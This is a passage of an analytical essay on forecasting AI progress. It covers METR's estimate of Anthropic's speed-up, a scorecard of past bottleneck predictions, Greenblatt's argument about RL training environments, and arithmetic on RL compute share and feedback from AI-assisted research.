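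METR's investigation at Anthropic estimates the recent change in more detail, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. According to Globaia, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods.

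The choice of models makes a large difference here too. When METR included other developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold, which matches the ratio of 18.2 to 12.8 in Epoch AI's data. If Anthropic was behind in 2025, some of its recent gain was catching up, and 1.4 is the better figure for the field. But 1.4 is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks, because those models' scores were then too high. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

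*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, the input that grew was research labour, which the usual sequence of bottlenecks leaves out. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence it found most informative.

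It is also too early to say whether the recent gains are a one-off jump or a lasting increase in the growth rate. *Over eight months of progress in two* raised this question about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. Understanding AI made a similar point about Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon strongly contributed to the impression that progress was accelerating. One model far above a trend line is consistent with either explanation, so forecasters need several later models, measured on the same scale, to tell which is right.

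### How past predictions turned out

The next table lists predictions about what would limit progress, or how soon developers would overcome a limit. Some of the verdicts are provisional.

| Prediction | Source and year | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text runs out by 2024 | Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Failed |
| Developers use up the effective stock of text between 2026 and 2032 | Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Cannot be judged |
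| Packaging and memory limit chip production more than processors do | Epoch AI, 2024 | Held in 2025 |
| Power is the tightest limit on training runs by 2030 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Too early |
| Scaling existing RL methods leads to more frequent model releases | Interconnects, 2025 | Held |
| RL on tasks that take hours or days is more likely to disappoint than succeed | Interconnects, 2025 | Looks too pessimistic |
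| Models find it very hard to build their own practice environments | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025 | Failed for simple environments |
| Even odds that AI can do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028 | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025 | Too early |
| Even odds that AI learns on the job as well as a person by 2032 | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025 | Too early |
| Developers pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year | Erdil and colleagues, 2025 | Not true after five months; unclear since |
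| Time horizons grow more slowly once RL uses a large share of compute | A comment on *METR Time Horizons*, 2026 | No sign of it so far |

The prediction about release frequency can be checked against the release dates of Anthropic's Opus model. New versions came out 75 and 111 days apart in 2025, and 70, 42 and 57 days apart between February and July 2026.

The conclusion about long RL tasks relies on Shah's remark that attempts now last up to a week. His remark shows that developers run such attempts, but not how much models learn from them. Interconnects suspected in 2025 that OpenAI had trained its research agent on short component skills and relied on prompting to combine them. Developers may still use a similar approach.

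Patel was only partly wrong to doubt that models could make their own training environments. In *SPADE*, a model writes its own games and simulated tools and learns from them, but nobody has shown a model doing this for a job as complicated as editing Patel's podcast. His tax forecast is also still unresolved. Agents now make few mistakes on short office tasks, but spending a week chasing missing invoices by email is much harder.

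The comment about RL and compute gave a plausible reason for a slowdown. Developers could increase RL compute 10- or 100-fold while it was a small part of training, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up much of the budget. The commenter also noticed that the 80% time horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. The ECI has not slowed since then. However, the prediction was about the time horizon, which within months stopped giving reliable values for the best models.

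The predictions that held were about things already happening, such as chipmakers running short of memory. The prediction that failed most clearly, about text, assumed that developers would keep using the same kind of data in the same way. This pattern may be a coincidence, since there were only eleven predictions and several were by the same people.

### Why the remembered cases mislead

People tend to remember bottlenecks that seemed serious and that developers then overcame. That makes shortages look more dramatic and easier to relieve than they usually are.

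People forget many false alarms about bottlenecks. According to Interconnects, researchers once thought RL on maths and code would need models trained to grade each step of a solution. Scoring only the final answer turned out to work better at scale, and few people now describe the lack of step-by-step grading as a bottleneck that AI overcame. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast also considered the time data takes to pass through a very large model, a limit that hardly anyone discusses today.

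The sequence also omits bottlenecks that were never relieved, because it covers only language models, which kept improving. Interconnects notes that training robots for complex tasks entirely by RL is still not the leading approach, partly because robots can't practise millions of times in parallel as easily as software can. A history of AI that covered robotics equally would include more lasting bottlenecks.

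The dates also look neater in hindsight than they were. o1 is an obvious turning point because OpenAI announced it as a new kind of model, but whatever improved non-reasoning models during 2024 had no launch. Anyone who starts from famous releases and then looks for changes in the trend will tend to credit those releases for the changes.

Some of those who name bottlenecks, such as Mechanize, Sutton and Javed, also sell the remedy. They may be right, but their warnings reach more people than warnings from researchers with nothing to sell. A fairer sample would be predictions recorded in advance, each with a date and a measurement that could prove it wrong.

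## Why naming a bottleneck does not forecast the trend

In a September 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that better RL environments would drive much of AI progress over the next year or two, but probably wouldn't push it above the existing trend. He partly disagreed with some people who believed that developers had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that AI would improve much faster once they had good ones.

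Greenblatt had recently seen a similar expectation fail. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written a month earlier, he says he had found the case for an RL-driven jump in 2025 fairly compelling. Such a jump might have raised the time horizon on METR's tasks to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Progress was therefore perhaps 50% faster than before, but there was no very large jump, even though developers had greatly scaled up RL.

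### Why better environments might only sustain the trend

Greenblatt attributes the smooth trend in past progress to many hard-won advances, without which progress would have slowed. The trend depends on a steady supply of promising ideas, which companies have maintained by putting exponentially more effort into finding them. People inside the companies often thought the latest advance would push progress above the trend. A promising idea is no reason to expect that, because the trend already relies on such ideas, though a lack of them would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

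He also believed that better environments had caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so a line fitted to that period already includes their contribution. Environments would have to improve faster than before to push progress above the line.

Developers could try to achieve this by putting more people and money into training environments, but they would have to take both from other work. Greenblatt assumes that the other work was nearly as useful, so the move would gain little.

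He estimates that a compute multiplier of 4 is worth about half a year of progress. A full year then corresponds to a multiplier of 4 × 4 = 16, and a multiplier of m is worth log m / log 16 years. On this scale, a twofold improvement is worth only about three months and a tenfold improvement about ten months.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that better environments contribute a factor of 2 each year and everything else contributes a factor of 8. A developer moves staff to environments, which raises the first factor to 3 and lowers the second to 6. The product is then 18 instead of 16, which puts the developer about two weeks ahead of the trend after a year. Even if the second factor had stayed at 8, the product would be 24 and the developer would be less than two months ahead.

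The assumption about other work is the easiest to doubt. It holds if developers already divide their effort sensibly, but a company with few people who can build environments and little spare compute to test them may have overlooked a large gain. Experiments by He and colleagues showed that dividing a training budget badly can significantly worsen results, but nobody outside the leading companies knows whether those companies were making this mistake.

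Greenblatt also accepted that a breakthrough could disrupt the trend. He counted perhaps two big enough in about 20 years: training deep neural networks at scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and possibly scaling up pretraining, starting with GPT-1. At one per decade, the chance of at least one in the next two years is about 18%. He was also open to a rate of one every 7 years or one every 20 years, which give 25% and 10%. Two past cases are too few to tell which rate is right.

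### Four reasons to expect a jump

Developers may have started improving environments too late for the trend to include much of the benefit. Greenblatt replied that companies change their priorities all the time, and the trend already reflects the gains from doing so. A jump above the trend would require environments to be both largely neglected and much more valuable than other uses of the money, and he saw little public evidence for this. Environments were still a key bottleneck in January 2026, which supports a late start but doesn't show that they were worth far more than the alternatives.

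AI might also soon build high-quality environments by itself, but Greenblatt expected it to help people build mediocre ones long before that. The benefit would therefore arrive gradually, and some of it was already in the trend. He saw no reason to expect a sudden jump within a year. *SPADE* and other automated pipelines show that AI learned to build simple environments sooner than he expected, but it has improved gradually, as he predicted.

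A third group expected progress to speed up when companies stopped botching their training runs. Developers get only one or a few attempts at their largest runs, often on a new cluster, and many go wrong. Greenblatt thought they would keep making such mistakes as long as they kept scaling up. He also argued that better execution would be worth at most a factor of 4 in compute, or half a year of progress. If a large run wasted more than three quarters of its compute, the developer could train at a quarter of the size until it had solved the problem. This limit assumes the developer notices how badly the run is going, which may be hard without a successful run to compare it with.

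The last argument was about verification, or ways to check a model's work. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the result was rumoured to come from a new method of checking written proofs. Greenblatt guessed that the method was real but worth less than a quarter of a year of progress on software tasks, or a multiplier below 2. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without that method.

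AI has since become much better at maths. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems in mid-2026. This doesn't contradict Greenblatt, who limited his claim to work outside maths. A general method of verification should also have helped with hard-to-check parts of programming, such as writing clean code. In April 2026, Greenblatt still considered the code from large autonomous projects low quality, though he had found ways to improve it.

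### How the forecast has fared

METR's time horizon estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress has exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. In the August post for Redwood Research, he extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days. At that rate, a starting point of 3.6 hours, GPT-5's horizon on METR's January task set, gives a prediction of 7.5 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was measured at 12 hours, but its uncertainty interval includes 7.5 hours.

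The other measures suggest he was too cautious. The record ECI score and METR's study of Anthropic point to faster progress since October 2025, though the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Greenblatt changed his forecast within months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he wrote that he had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 and now expected it to be considerably faster. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

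He was most wrong about software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now put the ratio at around 20, which meant a horizon of between a month and several years. In September 2025, he had calculated that on-trend progress would bring month-long, easily checked tasks within reach in three years, but for this subset of them it took about six months.

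He bases these estimates on his own trials and other demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost unaided, rather than on a standard test. His explanation is that easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model on easily checked tasks with RL, and an agent doing such a task can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until it passes them. He had allowed for the first effect but underestimated the second.

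In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who had to revise their views greatly after METR's report had made a mistake earlier, because six weeks before the report Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

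Other forecasters who relied on trends made the same mistake. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the time horizon looked clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

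Greenblatt's expectation of roughly steady progress was therefore too low, but his narrower claim about environments has held up better. METR tentatively attributes most of the current speed-up at Anthropic to AI help with research, but building environments is part of AI research, so some of that help may have produced better environments. If so, the best objection to his essay was that AI would build its own environments, which he had conceded could eventually speed up progress. Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence whether this happened.

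### The same argument applied to pessimists

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel noted that developers were paying a whole supply chain for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and took the effort as a discouraging sign that they were not.

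Developers may have to keep teaching models one skill after another, but this doesn't mean that progress will slow. They were already doing so throughout the period in which analysts measured the trend. It is a reason to expect slower progress only if each new skill takes more time or money than the last.

Models also improved while the supposed obstacles remained. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says he saw no progress on learning from experience or on models' understanding of the world before coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025. He attributes the change to more data and compute, which made mistakes at each step rarer. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 200-step task without error 13% of the time. At 99.7%, it does so 55% of the time. Greater reliability can make an agent useful even if it learns nothing from one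 job to the next.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 among the revisions that followed METR's report.

A shortage can slow progress for a while without changing the long-run trend. For example, if models gained 16 ECI points a year in normal times and 8 during a shortage, and a six-month shortage followed each normal year, they would gain 20 points every 18 months, or 13.3 a year. Someone who noticed that a shortage had started should expect only 4 points in the next six months, but still 13.3 a year in the long run. If the next shortage lasted two years instead, the average over that cycle would fall to 10.7 points a year.

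The long-run forecast depends on whether a shortage will last longer than past ones or slow progress more while it lasts. Developers can probably ease a shortage of training tasks in a new field within a year. Memory factories and grid connections take several years to build, so pessimists who cite shortages of memory or power have a stronger case.

### Shortages with no substitute or a known date

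A bottleneck should change a forecast if developers can't get around it. They got around the limited supply of text because filtering, repetition and RL all reduced the need for new pages. AI's judgement may be a bottleneck they can't get around. In his April essay, Greenblatt wrote that it was improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to act as an agent, especially in work that is hard to train with RL.

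He suspects that judgement in such work comes mostly from pretraining, where he thinks progress is two to three times slower than overall. If he is right, forecasts for this work should assume progress at a third to a half of the overall pace. This is one researcher's impression, and he also thought pretraining might improve unusually quickly in 2026.

Forecasters should also adjust their forecasts if they can estimate when growth in an input will slow. Greenblatt expects compute growth to start slowing by about 2029 because of limits on chip production or investment. The projection of data-centre electricity use discussed earlier implies that AI compute would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold.

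The effect depends on how much of the trend comes from compute. If compute and better methods each account for half of a 14-point annual gain, and methods keep improving at the same rate, this slowdown reduces the gain to about 10 points. If methods also improve more slowly, in the same proportion, because researchers need more compute for experiments, the gain falls to about 7 points.

Wiblin adds that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI compute has grown much faster, partly because newer chips do more and partly because AI has taken a larger share of chip production. That share can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth has to end.

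### Gains that come only once

RL's share of compute has the same limit. Suppose a developer's total compute triples every year, and RL's share rises from 5% to 50% in 18 months and then stays there.

| Time | Total compute | RL | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 18 months | 520 | 260 | 260 |
| 30 months | 1,559 | 779 | 779 |

RL compute grows 52-fold in the first 18 months, or about 14-fold a year. After that, it can only triple each year, along with total compute. Raising RL's share from 50% to 100% would only double RL compute once more, and would leave nothing for pretraining. If a model's score rose in proportion to the logarithm of RL compute, progress would be 2.4 times as fast during those 18 months as after them.

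The February 2026 prediction that time horizons would grow more slowly once RL takes a large share of compute relies on this arithmetic. Under that prediction, the doubling time would return from about three and a half months to the older seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Two years of the faster growth would still leave horizons about 11 times as long as the slower growth would have. Horizons would stay roughly two years ahead of the slower trend, but that lead would stop increasing.

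The ECI shows no such slowdown so far. RL may still have room to grow, since the public estimates of its share are rough. Other changes may also have contributed to the earlier acceleration. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more RL, more compute per answer and explicit reasoning within the same few months, which makes the effects hard to separate.

Alternatively, RL's contribution may have shrunk while something else made up for it. Greenblatt had expected slower progress in 2026, partly because developers had already made the easy gains from RL. By April, he expected them to scale up pretraining substantially that year, with large returns. His essay explains that a replacement is likely because a steady trend always consists of successive temporary gains. A forecaster should therefore lower the forecast only if the gain now ending was unusually large, and only by the amount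 it exceeded what a typical successor would add.

### When relief feeds back on itself

If AI builds training environments, each better model can build better environments for the next one. Greenblatt conceded that this could make progress faster than exponential, in the same way that automating the rest of AI research could.

Whether it does depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose a 10% improvement in a model leads to environments that make its successor a further 2% better. That 2% leads to another 0.4%, and so on, for a total of

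10% / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%.

The feedback adds a quarter to each improvement and then dies out. If each improvement led to another at least as large, progress would continue without any other source of gains. Environments alone probably fall well short of this. In April, Greenblatt was unsure how well AI could automate building them, because it is hard to check whether an environment is sound and unclear how much harm flawed ones do.

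The feedback from AI help with all research could be much stronger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If they normally contribute equally and compute grows at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
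2. Better methods require both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine in Cobb–Douglas form, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the first range.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10.

Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12. But Kwa's estimate of research output per person, based on code written in the second quarter, was only about 2.5. In Cotra's formula, that would make methods improve 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast, the lowest figure METR said would not surprise it. AI's help may have grown since then, or one of the estimates may be wrong. The formula is also sensitive to labour's share. If that share is a third instead of half, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, making methods improve three times as fast takes 27 times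 as much labour instead of 9.

Predicting where the feedback leads also requires knowing how fast it is growing. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would prefer AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. When they kept only the runs of their model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the feedback in many of the fastest runs grew more quickly than those two figures imply. Extending the recent pace with no further feedback gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters.

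### Combining the trend with known changes

These conditions suggest a procedure for making a forecast.

1. Choose a measure and fit its trend over more than one period. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, revised their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Over two years, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives 21-fold growth and one of 4 months gives 64-fold, a larger difference than most bottlenecks would make.
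2. List the changes in inputs expected during the forecast period, with a date and a size for each. "Environments are scarce" has neither, but "compute growth falls from threefold to 1.7-fold in 2029" has both.
3. Cross out any change that resembles what happened while the trend was forming.
4. Estimate how much each remaining change would raise or lower the annual gain, or how long it would delay it.
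5. Widen the range of outcomes to allow for breakthroughs and failures that nobody has listed.

The table applies the third and fourth steps to some examples.

| Change | Is it already in the trend? | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run short in a new field | Yes | None for overall progress |
| Environments keep getting better | Yes | None |
| RL's share of compute stops rising | The trend includes the rise, but not its end | Lower the pace by the part that new methods won't replace |
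| Growth in world compute slows | Only in part | Lower the pace from the expected date |
| AI does more of the research | Only in recent months | Raise the pace |
| A developer postpones a training run | Mostly not | Delay that developer's next model |

The last row has a recent example. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report from November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement. A single delay postpones later models without necessarily slowing the pace after it, but repeated delays would slow the pace too.

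The choice of period in the first step can lead to double counting, because a trend fitted to 2026 already includes some of AI's help with research. A forecaster who starts from that trend should add only further increases in that help. A single model can also distort a short trend. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's figures show progress speeding up 1.9-fold with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold with the break at Opus 4.6, mostly because of one exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview.

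Changes can also cancel out. In the earlier example, slower growth in compute reduced the annual gain from 14 ECI points to about 10. If AI help with research then made progress 1.4 times as fast, the gain would return to between 14 and 15 points, and the trend would look unchanged. A forecaster who adjusted for only one of these changes would be less accurate than one who adjusted for neither.
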